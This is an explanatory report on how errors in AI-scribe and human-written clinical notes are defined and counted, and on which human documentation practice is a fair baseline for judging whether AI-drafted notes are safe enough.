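# Choosing the human baseline for judging whether AI-written clinical notes are safe enough

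## How clinical notes are made and how their errors are counted

A clinical note is the written account of one encounter between a patient and a clinician, covering what the patient reported, what the clinician found and concluded, and what should happen next. Clinicians used to type or dictate nearly all of these notes, or have an assistant take them down. Many now leave the first draft to an AI scribe, which is software that records the visit, transcribes it and drafts the note with a large language model. Adoption has been fast. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, cite a figure that nearly a third of medical groups had adopted them by early 2024. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, cite a directory that listed over 88 such products in August 2025, up from 40 sixteen months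 earlier.

AI drafts and human-written notes both contain errors, so defenders of the software often argue that an AI note is acceptable if it is no worse than a human one. Testing that claim requires knowing which human note is the comparison, how it was made, and how researchers counted the errors in each.

### The note and its parts

The most important reader of a note is the next clinician to see the patient, though insurers, auditors and courts may read it too. Most notes follow the SOAP format (subjective, objective, assessment, plan), which the physician Lawrence Weed promoted in the 1960s. According to *For Whom the Note Scrolls*, a history of the medical record, Weed wanted the format to make trainees organise their thoughts as well as inform their colleagues.

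The subjective part is the history: symptoms, past illnesses and operations, family and social circumstances, and medicines. The objective part contains the examination, measurements and test results. The assessment is the clinician's diagnosis or list of problems, and the plan covers treatment, further tests and follow-up. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* gives the example of a patient who reports a headache and poor sleep. The vital signs are normal but the temples are tender. The clinician concludes that stress and lack of sleep are the likely cause, and recommends an over-the-counter painkiller, stress management and a regular sleep schedule.

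Only some of this has to be said aloud. The patient describes the headache, but the clinician finds the tender temples by touch and may not state the conclusion until writing the note.

### Four ways of making one

In the first arrangement, the clinician types the note into the patient's electronic record during the visit or, often, well after it. Anderson and colleagues cite a figure showing that physicians in outpatient specialties average nearly two hours of documentation a day outside working hours. A clinician who types in the evening works from memory and any notes jotted down earlier. Many clinicians also paste in text from earlier notes. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation by O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), links this habit to "note bloat". Because one person does everything, there is usually no separate draft to study.

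A human scribe writes the note for the clinician, during or after the visit. *Scribe Impacts on Provider Experience, Operations, and Teaching* describes a programme in emergency medicine whose scribes were college students or recent graduates. They learned on the job, and the company that ran the programme considered them proficient after 15 shifts and skilled after 45. They recorded the history, the examination findings, the possible diagnoses and the doctor's reasoning, then sent the chart to the clinician to review, amend and sign. Pranaat, Mohan and colleagues (2017) report in *Use of Simulation Based on an Electronic Health Records Environment* that training elsewhere ranges from formal courses to none, and that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires physicians to authenticate every note a scribe writes. A scribe in the room can see a doctor press on an abdomen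 but won't know what the doctor felt unless the doctor says so.

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) describes two forms of dictation. In front-end dictation, the physician speaks directly into a field of the electronic record, speech recognition software turns the words into text, and the physician corrects the text before saving it. In back-end dictation, the physician records the whole account, the software converts it to text, a professional transcriptionist edits the text, and the physician reviews and signs it. For the study's 217 back-end notes, the median wait for the transcriptionist's version was about an hour, and the median time from then until the physician signed was more than 23 hours. In both forms, the software processes only the physician's summary of the visit, not the patient's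 own words.

An AI scribe starts from the visit itself. O´Kane and colleagues divide the process into five steps:

1. A microphone picks up the conversation.
2. Speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript that labels each speaker.
3. A language model drafts a note from the transcript, sometimes with material from the patient's existing record.
4. The clinician reviews the draft and approves it.
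5. The final text goes into the record.

Mistakes can enter at the second step, transcription, or the third, drafting the note. Transcription should reproduce what was said, while drafting takes judgment about what is relevant and what can safely be left out. Engineers grade transcription by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software mistook, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, Pines and colleagues, 2026) explains that accents, background noise and several people talking at once cause transcription errors, while unsupported statements more commonly come from the language model. A misheard word may never reach the note, because the model may leave that passage out, and the note can still be wrong when the transcript is perfect.

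Human scribes, dictation and AI scribes all produce a draft note, which becomes the signed note once the responsible clinician has reviewed it and it enters the patient's record. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells professionals to check the output every time and correct any inaccuracy before it enters the record. Most error counts for AI scribes nonetheless describe drafts. Draper's and Anderson's teams graded text that no clinician had edited. Zhou's team, which studied dictation, examined the same notes before and after each round of correction.

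### Types of error

Draper and colleagues sort errors into three types and give an example of each. An omission is relevant information from the visit that the note leaves out, such as a patient's nocturia (waking at night to urinate). A hallucination is a statement with no basis in the visit, such as "no chest pain" when nobody mentioned chest pain. A factual inaccuracy contradicts what somebody said or did, such as recording symptoms as a week old when they have lasted a year.

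Many researchers group the last two as commission, meaning any false or unsupported information in the note. A wrong drug is a typical example. Anderson and colleagues graded one AI note that listed an anticonvulsant instead of entacapone, a medicine for Parkinson's disease.

The types of error are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) tested a scribe that recorded a patient's allergy to prawns as "nil known". They counted this as an error of commission, although the note also omits the allergy. An unsupported statement may also be true. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters marked a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy (confusion due to liver failure) as a hallucination because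 nobody on the call had used the term. But the callers had mentioned cirrhosis and an altered mental state, and a doctor might well infer the diagnosis from those.

Some teams add their own error categories. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, University of California, Davis, 2026) used "accidental inclusion" for real remarks that were put in the wrong place, such as an anxiety medicine that belonged to the patient's spouse. Draper's team would probably have called that a factual inaccuracy, and Anderson's team had a grade of "partially correct". Two careful teams could therefore report different hallucination rates for the same notes.

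### What graders check the note against

To count errors, a grader needs a reference standard, a record treated as the truth about the visit. Draper's team used a transcript that a person had validated, reasoning that human summaries vary too much and have no standard format. But a transcript captures only speech. If a doctor examines an abdomen without speaking, the transcript won't support a correct sentence about the abdomen, and a grader won't notice if that sentence is missing. The same is true of the label on a medicine box that nobody reads aloud. Facts that the software properly took from the patient's existing record can look like inventions to a grader who has only the transcript. A transcript also includes small talk, so someone has to decide which remarks missing from the note count as omissions.

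Studies usually count errors in dictated notes by comparing the notes with the dictation. Zhou's team made its own transcript of each physician's audio, playing it repeatedly and at different speeds. This is a good way to find "verapamil" where the physician said "Rapamune", but it would miss a wrong history dictated by a physician who misremembered the visit. An error rate for dictation therefore mostly measures how well the text matches the physician's words, rather than how accurately those words describe the visit.

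A live observer can see a silent examination but can't hear what the physician hears through the stethoscope. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) used observers and audio to check whether emergency physicians had asked the questions and performed the examinations that their notes described.

Experts can also decide beforehand what a note should contain. Anderson and colleagues graded notes of simulated visits against lists of key elements, the facts that two clinicians had decided each note should include. This makes grading consistent, but a note can omit a fact that isn't on the list without penalty, and the list has no entry for invented facts that nobody foresaw.

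Other teams use a full note written by an expert as the reference. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), specialists who had never met the patients wrote the reference notes from recordings and transcripts. An expert's note contains only what the expert chose to record, which can badly distort the error count. Pranaat and colleagues treated anything in a scribe's note that the expert's note lacked as an error of commission, so a true detail that the expert thought too minor to write down would be counted as false.

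The last option is the physician's own memory. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians, typically about four hours after the visit, whether the AI draft left out anything they would have included themselves. Physicians know what they examined in silence, which no recording captures, but they won't notice if the draft omits something they have forgotten. A later audit may also have only memory to rely on, because the wording NHS England suggests for patients includes a promise to delete the recording once the clinician has checked the notes.

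### One visit, several error rates

The error rate depends on the denominator, even when the errors and the reference are settled. In an invented example, a visit produces a 500-word note, which is a realistic length because the dictations in Zhou's sample averaged 507 words and the AI notes in Anderson's averaged 444. Experts have listed 40 key elements for the visit. The note omits 6 of them, gets 2 wrong and records the other 32 correctly.

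| Way of counting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per note | 6 + 2 | 8 |
| Errors per 100 words | 8 ÷ 500 × 100 | 1.6 |
| Wrong statements per 100 words | 2 ÷ 500 × 100 | 0.4 |
| Share of key elements omitted or wrong | 8 ÷ 40 | 20% |
| Share of key elements omitted | 6 ÷ 40 | 15% |
| Share wrong among the key elements that the note does include | 2 ÷ 34 | 5.9% |
| Share of notes with at least one error | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% |

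Of the 34 key facts in this note, 32 are right, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 94% accurate. If the key facts left out of the note are also counted, a critic could just as truthfully say that one in five is missing or wrong.

Error rates per 100 words depend on which text's words are counted. Zhou and colleagues divide by the words in the reference transcript, which for a dictation is about as long as the note. The transcript of a whole conversation is much longer. If the invented visit ran to 2,000 spoken words, the same 8 errors would come to 0.4 per 100 words of transcript. The definition of an error also varies. Zhou's team counted every inserted, deleted or substituted word, so "in the right breast" for "under the right breast" is one error, and so is a wrong suffix. A key element is a whole clinical fact, so no conversion factor turns one rate into the other. Some evaluations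 of AI scribes use sentences instead, dividing hallucinations by the sentences in the note but omissions by the sentences in the transcript, so the two rates have different denominators even within one evaluation.

The share of notes with at least one error depends on how the errors cluster. If ten notes contain eight errors, 10% of the notes have an error when all eight are in the same note, and 80% do when each is in a different note. Longer notes are also more likely to contain at least one error. In every row of the table, a misspelt street name counts as much as a wrong dose unless the graders also score severity.

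### Rating quality with the PDQI-9

Many evaluations report a quality score alongside an error count or instead of one. The usual instrument is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). Raters score a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities, for a total of 9 to 45: up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (Stetson, Bakken and colleagues, 2012) reports a test of the instrument with 31 physicians on admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries. The raters agreed well, with a coefficient of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. Physicians had written the notes, years before language models were used to write them.

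Researchers have since altered the instrument to suit AI scribes. Draper's team used ten items, for a maximum of 50. Palm and colleagues dropped the "up-to-date" item and added items on fairness and fit with the specialty, plus a yes-or-no question about hallucinations. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* uses eight items, one of them reworded. A total of 40 is 89% of the maximum on the original scale and 80% on the ten-item one, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

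The larger limitation is that the PDQI-9 rates a note but does not count its errors. Palm and colleagues quote a description of it as "not designed to assess the presence or absence of specific note components". Accuracy is one of its nine items, and a rater can judge it only by knowing something about the visit, because a false sentence can read as fluently as a true one. If one of the two wrong facts in the invented note were a tenfold overdose, a strict rater might give the note 1 out of 5 for accuracy, but with full marks on the other eight items it would still score 41 out of 45.

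## Which human performance an AI note should be compared with

The argument from human error, which holds that an AI note is acceptable if it is no worse than a human one, has four premises:

1. The alternative to the AI note is the human note that the clinic produces now.
2. The error rates of the two notes measure the same thing.
3. Equal error rates mean equal harm to patients.
4. Matching present practice is good enough.

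The conclusion depends on all four premises. Later sections test the second, third and fourth. The first also needs testing, even though it seems obvious, because it includes two claims that can be wrong, one about what the clinic's notes are like today and one about what the clinic would do if it turned the software down.

Even within one group of hospitals, a "human note" may be written by a physician alone or with a human scribe. Burns (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden*, summarises a study of more than 198,000 emergency visits at four sites. Physicians worked without a scribe in 87.7% of the visits, with a human scribe in 8% and with an AI scribe in 4.3%. Compared with having no scribe, a human scribe cut the median documentation time by about 3.3 minutes per note and an AI scribe cut it by 1.6. On these figures, switching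 to an AI scribe saves time for a physician who had no scribe but adds time for one who had a human scribe. The figures measure documentation time, but whether AI notes compare well on errors can also depend on which human baseline is used.

### Five candidate baselines

| Human baseline | The note that the AI note has to match |
|---|---|
| Replaced practice | The note this clinic would produce without the AI scribe |
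| Average practice | The typical note across many clinicians or clinics |
| Best achievable practice | The note a clinic could get with good staff, enough time and the best tools on offer |
| Unhurried work from a recording | The note a person writes with no patient waiting and the recording to hand |
| Error-free record | A note with nothing false in it and nothing relevant missing |

If the baseline is an error-free record, the AI notes are judged directly against the reference standard. Every other baseline requires its own set of human notes, graded against the same standard as the AI notes.

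The documentation practice that the AI replaces has the strongest claim to be the baseline, because comparing against it shows whether a clinic's patients will end up with better or worse records. But the worse a clinic's current notes are, the more errors its AI scribe can make and still pass, so the same product can be acceptable in one clinic and unacceptable in another. This baseline also has to be measured locally, and Biro and colleagues concede that most American health care organisations may be unable to test the software themselves.

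Using average practice as the baseline avoids that burden, because one large study could serve everyone. But a clinic with unusually good notes could then adopt a product that beats the average and still make its own records worse. The AI's results may not apply to every clinic either. Shand and Morris (2026), in *Ambient voice technology in health care*, warn that evidence from one product or setting may not hold for another.

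Best achievable practice matters because a clinic usually has more options than accepting or refusing the software. It could hire human scribes, leave time between patients for writing, or have human scribes finalise AI drafts. Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, used remote scribes for this last option. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI scribes’ benefits stack up at Mass General Brigham* reports that the arrangement coincided with 41% less after-hours work and a two-thirds drop in notes still incomplete two days after the visit. Neither figure measures accuracy, and a clinic that can't afford the arrangement gains nothing from being judged against it.

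A recording lets researchers have several people and several products write up the same visit. In a study led by the Veterans Health Administration and summarised by NEJM Clinician, three clinicians and 11 AI scribes wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. This baseline can be too high because the writer, unlike a clinician in a busy surgery, has no patient waiting. It can also be too low because the writer has never seen the patient and misses whatever the clinician noticed without saying it aloud.

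The error-free record has public support even though it is impractical as a baseline. *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* reports interviews with women in Sweden, who forgave radiologists for missing a cancer far more readily than they would forgive software. Most expected health technology to make no mistakes. Two of the women gave a reason that deserves weight: a software fault repeats systematically, whereas one radiologist's bad day affects only a few patients.

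Professionals are also stricter with machines. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) surveyed staff of a Danish radiology department, including secretaries, about X-ray reports on knee osteoarthritis. The 44 people in the analysis would accept errors in 11.3% of reports by people and 6.8% of reports by AI. In earlier research, human readers made errors in 10–14% of such readings and the department's software in 13%, so neither would have met the limit for AI. If current practice also fails a standard, an AI tool's failure to meet it doesn't show that keeping current practice is safer.

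*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* rejects every human baseline, arguing that a doctor can't be the comparator for an AI system because the two reach decisions by different logic, and an error that is obvious to a person may not be obvious within the system's logic. That argument is about negligence, which depends on whether somebody should have known better. A wrong drug in a patient's record puts the patient at the same risk however it got there, so for a decision about adoption it makes sense to compare the notes rather than the reasoning behind them.

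### Replaced practice in one hospital

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) compared AI notes with the doctors' usual notes, which they were about to replace. Before a trial at Gold Coast Hospital in Australia, the team ran an AI scribe silently in five outpatient clinics while the doctors wrote their notes as usual. This produced 18 pairs of notes, each pair describing one visit. A senior clinician on the project team scored the notes on an eight-item version of the PDQI-9, with a maximum score of 40.

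The AI drafts averaged 37.1 and the doctors' notes 34.6. Most of the difference came from organisation (4.67 against 3.89 out of 5) and thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). The doctors' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy (4.83 against 4.67), a total difference of three rating points over the 18 notes.

This study makes the right comparison, but on a very small scale, and its faults bias the result in different directions. It compared unreviewed AI drafts with finished notes, which puts the software at a disadvantage. But the rater checked both against a transcript the AI system had produced, so a misheard word that reached the note would have looked correct. The doctors had also agreed to take part, which may have made them more careful than usual.

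### Hard cases

For a clinician who loses a good human scribe, it is little help that AI drafts may compare well with the notes of doctors who type alone. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Scribes in the Emergency Department* (Morey, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of scribe at the Mayo Clinic. Five early adopters worked with either a human or an AI scribe over 710 visits, and two physicians rated the notes without knowing which kind had helped. The AI-assisted notes scored lower for children. Scores for adults were similar, but physicians using the AI scribe spent more than twice as long in the notes section of the record (4.3 minutes per adult patient, against 1.8 with a human scribe) and wrote 60% of the text themselves instead of 31%.

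Whether the scribe's note is the right baseline depends on why the scribe left. In The Cavalier Daily's *U.Va. Health cuts scribe hours as AI documentation tools expand* (2026), student scribes at the University of Virginia say that a new emergency department schedule reduced or eliminated some of their shifts from 15 September. If a hospital would have kept its scribes without the AI software, the AI note replaces theirs. If budget cuts would have removed the scribes anyway, the alternative is a doctor typing alone, which is probably an easier standard to meet. Hospitals have an interest in blaming the budget, so they should have to document that it was the cause.

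*AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians* describes writing notes during the shift as best practice, partly for accuracy and patient safety. This suggests that notes written from memory at night are a low standard for comparison, although it is a professional norm and not a measurement of how much detail doctors forget by then. An AI scribe that produces better notes than these improves the record. A schedule that leaves time to write during the day might also do so, but a comparison with night-time notes alone would not test that option.

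PHTI's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) found mixed feedback on whether the software reduces after-hours documentation, so clinicians may still have to work on notes in the evening. A clinician who reviews AI drafts then still has to rely on memory to catch the software's mistakes. One doctor in the Gold Coast trial, who no longer remembered a visit clearly, said of a passage in the note, "I'm just trusting what it wrote down".

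**No full note would otherwise exist.** Another doctor there used to write "very minimalist letters" for Australia's disability insurance scheme because they took so much extra time, and now sends comprehensive summaries. Suppose the old letter contained 10 of a visit's 40 key elements, all correct, and the AI summary contains 34, of which 2 are wrong. The summary has 22 more correct facts than the letter, but also two false ones. When the alternative is almost no note, an AI note nearly always leaves out less, and can do worse only by including more false statements. Calling it "no worse" then requires deciding how many missing facts outweigh a false one.

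**The average hides very good and very poor note-writers.** Imagine a practice of ten clinicians who write equal numbers of notes, again with 40 key elements per visit. Five of them omit or misstate 3 elements per note and the other five 15, for an average of 9. An AI scribe that gets 8 wrong whoever uses it would beat that average, but errors per note would rise from 3 to 8 for half the patients and fall from 15 to 8 for the rest. If only the five weaker writers used it, the practice's average would fall to 5.5, but the practice would first have to grade its clinicians' notes to identify them. These numbers are invented, but some spread is likely wherever training varies as much as it does among human scribes.

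NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists reduced variability as a benefit of the software. In the invented practice, the software removes all the variability, but every patient whose clinician wrote good notes is worse off. The guidance also warns that some accents, dialects and speech impairments can make transcription less accurate. An average can therefore hide worse notes for a group of patients, just as it can for a group of clinicians.

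### Once most clinicians use AI

The documentation practice that AI replaces can be observed only for a while. *Beyond AI Scribes* (Akula, 2026) cites a count of 1,744 American hospitals with an AI documentation tool by mid-2025, nearly two-thirds of those that use the Epic record system. Kaiser Permanente provides AI scribes to more than 25,000 clinicians, according to Good Morning America. Some organisations introduce the software everywhere at once. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) examined such a launch across an entire academic health system. A launch like that leaves no group of clinicians still working the old way to compare with.

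Clinicians who still write their own notes after their colleagues adopt AI will be a poor substitute for a baseline measured beforehand. They may be the fastest typists or work in specialties that the software handles badly, and their note-writing skills may change as their colleagues stop writing notes.

When a clinic already uses an AI scribe, a new version replaces the old one, so it is reasonable to compare AI with AI. Dozens of products are on sale that could also serve as comparators. However, repeated comparisons of this kind can let errors increase gradually. Suppose a clinic's first scribe gets 8 of 40 key elements wrong, as its clinicians did, and the clinic accepts any update that gets at most one more wrong than the version before. After five updates, the scribe could get 13 wrong, although every update passed.

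A fixed human baseline prevents this, but the clinic has to collect it before launch, as the Gold Coast team did, and keep the notes and recordings for later comparison. NHS England's questions for adopters include how long a product keeps its audio and whether keeping it needs the patient's consent. The clinic would have to settle both before collecting its sample.

### What a fair human baseline requires

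Researchers in other fields have already found problems with how people are compared with machines. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, cite a claim that an image classifier had surpassed human performance, which was based on a comparison with one person. They ask researchers to recruit enough people with suitable expertise, exclude their own team members from the sample, and report how much the participants differ. Their own demonstration tested 134 people on learning new objects from one example.

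The "human scribe" in a study of clinical notes can be a physician. *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation (2026)* compared four AI scribes with a "human scribe" in simulated general practice consultations, but the human notes were written by the specialist family physicians who had played the GP. Their notes therefore count as clinicians' own notes in this report, and the result can't be applied to a scribe who is a college student with 15 shifts of experience.

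Cowley and colleagues also want people and machines to face the same trials, or closely matched ones. Routine records don't guarantee such a match. A University of Maryland summary of work by Preiksaitis and colleagues reports that emergency physicians used an AI scribe more often for less urgent visits, so a simple comparison of AI and human notes would partly compare easy visits with hard ones.

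Equal conditions are harder to define for fatigue. Cowley and colleagues advise removing needless fatigue when researchers aren't studying it, because otherwise the test understates human ability. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a related distinction between competence, which is what someone is able to do, and performance, which is what they do under the conditions of the test. A clinic choosing an AI scribe needs to know about performance. If its doctors write their notes at the end of a twelve-hour shift, a baseline from rested doctors doesn't represent their usual work. A researcher asking whether software can summarise a conversation as well as a person can is asking about competence, and should use rested doctors.

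To account for effort as well, evaluators should compare reviewed AI notes with reviewed human notes and report the clinician's time along with the errors. Otherwise, the Mayo Clinic's adult scores would make AI and human notes look equally good.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, turns such requirements into a checklist. It covers the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their working conditions and any differences between their test and the AI's. Evaluators without a human baseline have to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of reference. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, include baselines among the things to address before running a test. The timing matters for AI scribes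 because a vendor that picks the baseline after the test can choose one its product beats.

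## How accurate clinicians' own notes are

In clinics without human scribes, an AI scribe takes over notes that clinicians would otherwise write themselves. To check the accuracy of clinicians' own notes, researchers have to record or watch the visits, and few have done so. Their samples are small and they count different things, but each team found many omissions and many statements that the visit didn't support.

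### Notes checked against the visit

Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, sent eight actors to 36 physicians. The actors played four scripted cases, arrived unannounced and secretly recorded 105 visits. The team compared the notes with the recordings and counted 636 errors, about six per note. Physicians had left out 455 findings and charted 181 that never took place. Of the notes, 90% contained at least one error.

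Because the physicians thought the actors were real patients, they had no reason to write their notes more carefully than usual. But a recording doesn't capture examinations done in silence, so some of the 181 findings counted as false may describe examinations that took place.

Berdahl and colleagues also put observers in the room with nine emergency medicine residents (licensed doctors still in specialist training) for 180 visits at two teaching hospitals. The residents believed the study was about how they took histories and examined patients. Three other residents took part but withdrew their data after learning that the study was really about the accuracy of their notes.

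The team checked two sections of each note. The review of systems lists symptoms the patient has or lacks, grouped into 14 body systems, and the physical examination is also grouped by system. The scoring favoured the doctors. For instance, a doctor who pressed on a patient's neck got credit for examining both the neck and the musculoskeletal system.

Doctors documented 1,961 systems in the review of systems, and the recordings confirmed 755 of them, or 38.5%. That figure depends on how one reads a stock phrase. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor wrote that all other systems were negative, or something similar, and the team took this to mean that the doctor had covered all 14. If a doctor discussed five systems and added the phrase, the team therefore counted nine unsupported entries. When the team ignored the phrase and counted only the systems that doctors had listed themselves, the recordings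 still confirmed only 707 of 1,304, or 54.2%.

For the examination, the team set aside entries that an observer couldn't verify, such as "respirations unlabored". Observers confirmed 760 of the remaining 1,429 entries, or 53.2%. Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates. They had scored above 97% on a video test, but they may have missed manoeuvres that only a physician would notice, and they missed anything that happened when they weren't with the doctor. The true share of accurate entries is therefore probably somewhat higher.

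The headline of UCLA Health's *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds* goes further than these data allow. Berdahl's team didn't test diagnoses or plans, and it chose the two sections that it expected to contain the most automatic text. It also found that unsupported examination entries clustered where they mattered least:

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat examination unsupported | Heart and lung examination unsupported | Abdominal or genitourinary examination unsupported |
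|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat complaint | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal or genitourinary complaint | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

The cells add up to 7 unsupported entries out of 101 (7%) for the body region the patient had come about, and 75 out of 155 (48%) for other regions. Doctors nearly always examined a painful abdomen but often hadn't examined the same patient's throat. The numbers are small and nobody has validated this way of judging relevance, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

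Human scribes had helped with 88 of the 180 notes, so the sample mixes two baselines. Observation confirmed 36.7% of the review of systems and 53.6% of the examination in notes written with a scribe, compared with 40.1% and 52.8% in notes written without one. All the scribes worked at one hospital, so the study can't separate their effect from the hospital's, though the same nine doctors worked at both hospitals. The study was too small to detect a modest difference, but it gives no sign that having a scribe in the room solved the problem.

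Scripted cases and emergency visits differ from ordinary appointments. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) video-recorded 49 real visits to 11 primary care clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. (Michael Weiner led this team, not Saul Weiner of the actor study.) None of the clinicians had a scribe. On matters the patient raised, 31 of the 49 notes agreed with the transcript, but only 21 did on matters the clinician raised. Close to half of the notes contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but couldn't. The same reviewers still gave the notes an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy on the PDQI-9.

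More notes covered psychological or social issues when the clinician raised them (45) than when the patient did (22). Only 15 notes fully covered the medical issues that patients raised. The authors conclude that most issues raised by patients were missing, but their table counts notes rather than issues. A note that left out one issue of six was counted the same as a note that left out all six, so the share of issues that went missing is unknown.

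Grading clinicians' notes against visit transcripts also makes the notes look less accurate than they are. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a clinician describes a visit about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a patient whose underlying problem was metastatic cancer. The clinician and patient both knew about the cancer but didn't mention it aloud, so a grader using the transcript could mark a correct mention of it in the note as unsupported.

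Older research also found that records captured some kinds of care much better than others. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 15 reports that compared observed care with indirect evidence of it, including medical records. In the largest, observers sat in on more than 4,400 visits to family doctors. The records captured 92% of laboratory tests but only 8% of advice about diet. In a British study, records captured 83% of blood pressure measurements and about 30% of advice on smoking or alcohol. They almost never included such advice when the doctor hadn't given it. Both studies date from the 1990s, before most doctors had software that could fill in a note for them.

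### Errors that patients find

Patients can check the parts of a note they know about without a recording. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients at three American health systems that let them read their notes online. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had found a mistake, not counting misspellings. About 42% of the patients who found mistakes called their worst one serious. Among the 356 very serious mistakes that the team could classify, 98 concerned a diagnosis, 85 the medical history and 50 medicines or allergies. One patient reported a dose that was wrong by a factor of ten. Another, a pianist who had seen the doctor about hand pain, reported that the note recorded no pain in the hand.

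The 21.1% is the share of patients who reported an error, not the share of notes with errors. It was 9.9% among patients who had read one note and 27% among those who had read four or more. Only 21.7% of the patients invited answered, and nobody checked their reports against the visits. Some of the reports will reflect disagreements with the doctor rather than errors.

Other surveys found very different rates. In *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 patients (12.4%) had found an error, and in *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 (17.8%) had. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, a national survey in Sweden, half of the patients who had received mental health care had found an error, and about a third reported an omission. These rates are for whole records, which contain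 many notes by many people.

All of these rates are far below the 90% of notes in which Saul Weiner and colleagues found an error. Patients catch errors that a recording can't reveal, such as a mention of an operation they never had. But they can't replay the recording, and many wouldn't notice or mind that the doctor left out a symptom they had mentioned in passing. A low rate of patient complaints is therefore weak evidence that a clinic's notes are accurate, whether a person or an AI scribe drafted them.

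### Memory, templates, copying and billing

Michael Weiner and colleagues suggest that clinicians omit some information because they forget it, and Regenstrief Institute (2024), where the senior author works, adds a lack of time as a cause. Other omissions are deliberate, because a clinician may think that an issue is already settled or that another matters more. The team also compared each clinician's note quality with the share of notes the clinician usually finished within 24 hours, and found no clear pattern. With only 11 clinicians, this result doesn't rule out forgetting as a cause, but the claim that writing notes late makes them worse is still mostly an assumption.

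Templates, rather than forgetting, explain how an examination that never happened gets into a note. In the Veterans Affairs record system, a clinician who picks a template gets ready-made text, which may include examination findings, along with lists of medicines, allergies and recent results from the record. The clinician then has to change whatever doesn't apply. A busy doctor who skips this step can leave a false statement in the note, rather than just the omission that would result from leaving a blank page unfilled.

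In *Comparison of accuracy of physical examination findings in initial progress notes*, Yadav, Kazanji and colleagues (2017) studied this change at a Michigan hospital that had moved from paper to electronic records in 2012. They could check the 500 notes they reviewed without recordings because they chose patients whose findings couldn't vary. According to Fierce Healthcare, the five conditions included an amputated leg, a breathing tube and a stroke that had weakened one side of the body. For example, a note that recorded two normal legs in a patient with an amputated leg must be wrong.

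| Expected examination finding | Paper notes | Electronic notes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Omitted | 41.2% | 17.6% |
| Wrong | 4.4% | 24.4% |

The share of correct findings hardly changed, but doctors left out far less and got far more wrong. The researchers attributed this to templates, copied notes and macros (shortcuts that insert set text). The study covered one hospital with a new system, and its doctors may have improved with practice. Residents there made fewer errors of both kinds than senior doctors, so Berdahl's use of residents doesn't obviously exaggerate the problem.

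Copying is similar, except that the old text was written about the same patient. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, searched 104 million notes at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. These runs made up 50.1% of all the text, and their share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Slightly under half of the repeated text came from another author's note.

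Repeated text can still be accurate, since a patient who had diabetes last month still has it. Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a rational response to software that starts a new document for every visit, because doctors soon lose sight of anything they don't carry forward. But copying also carries mistakes forward, until there are too many copies to correct. A count of errors per note would then include the same old mistake many times.

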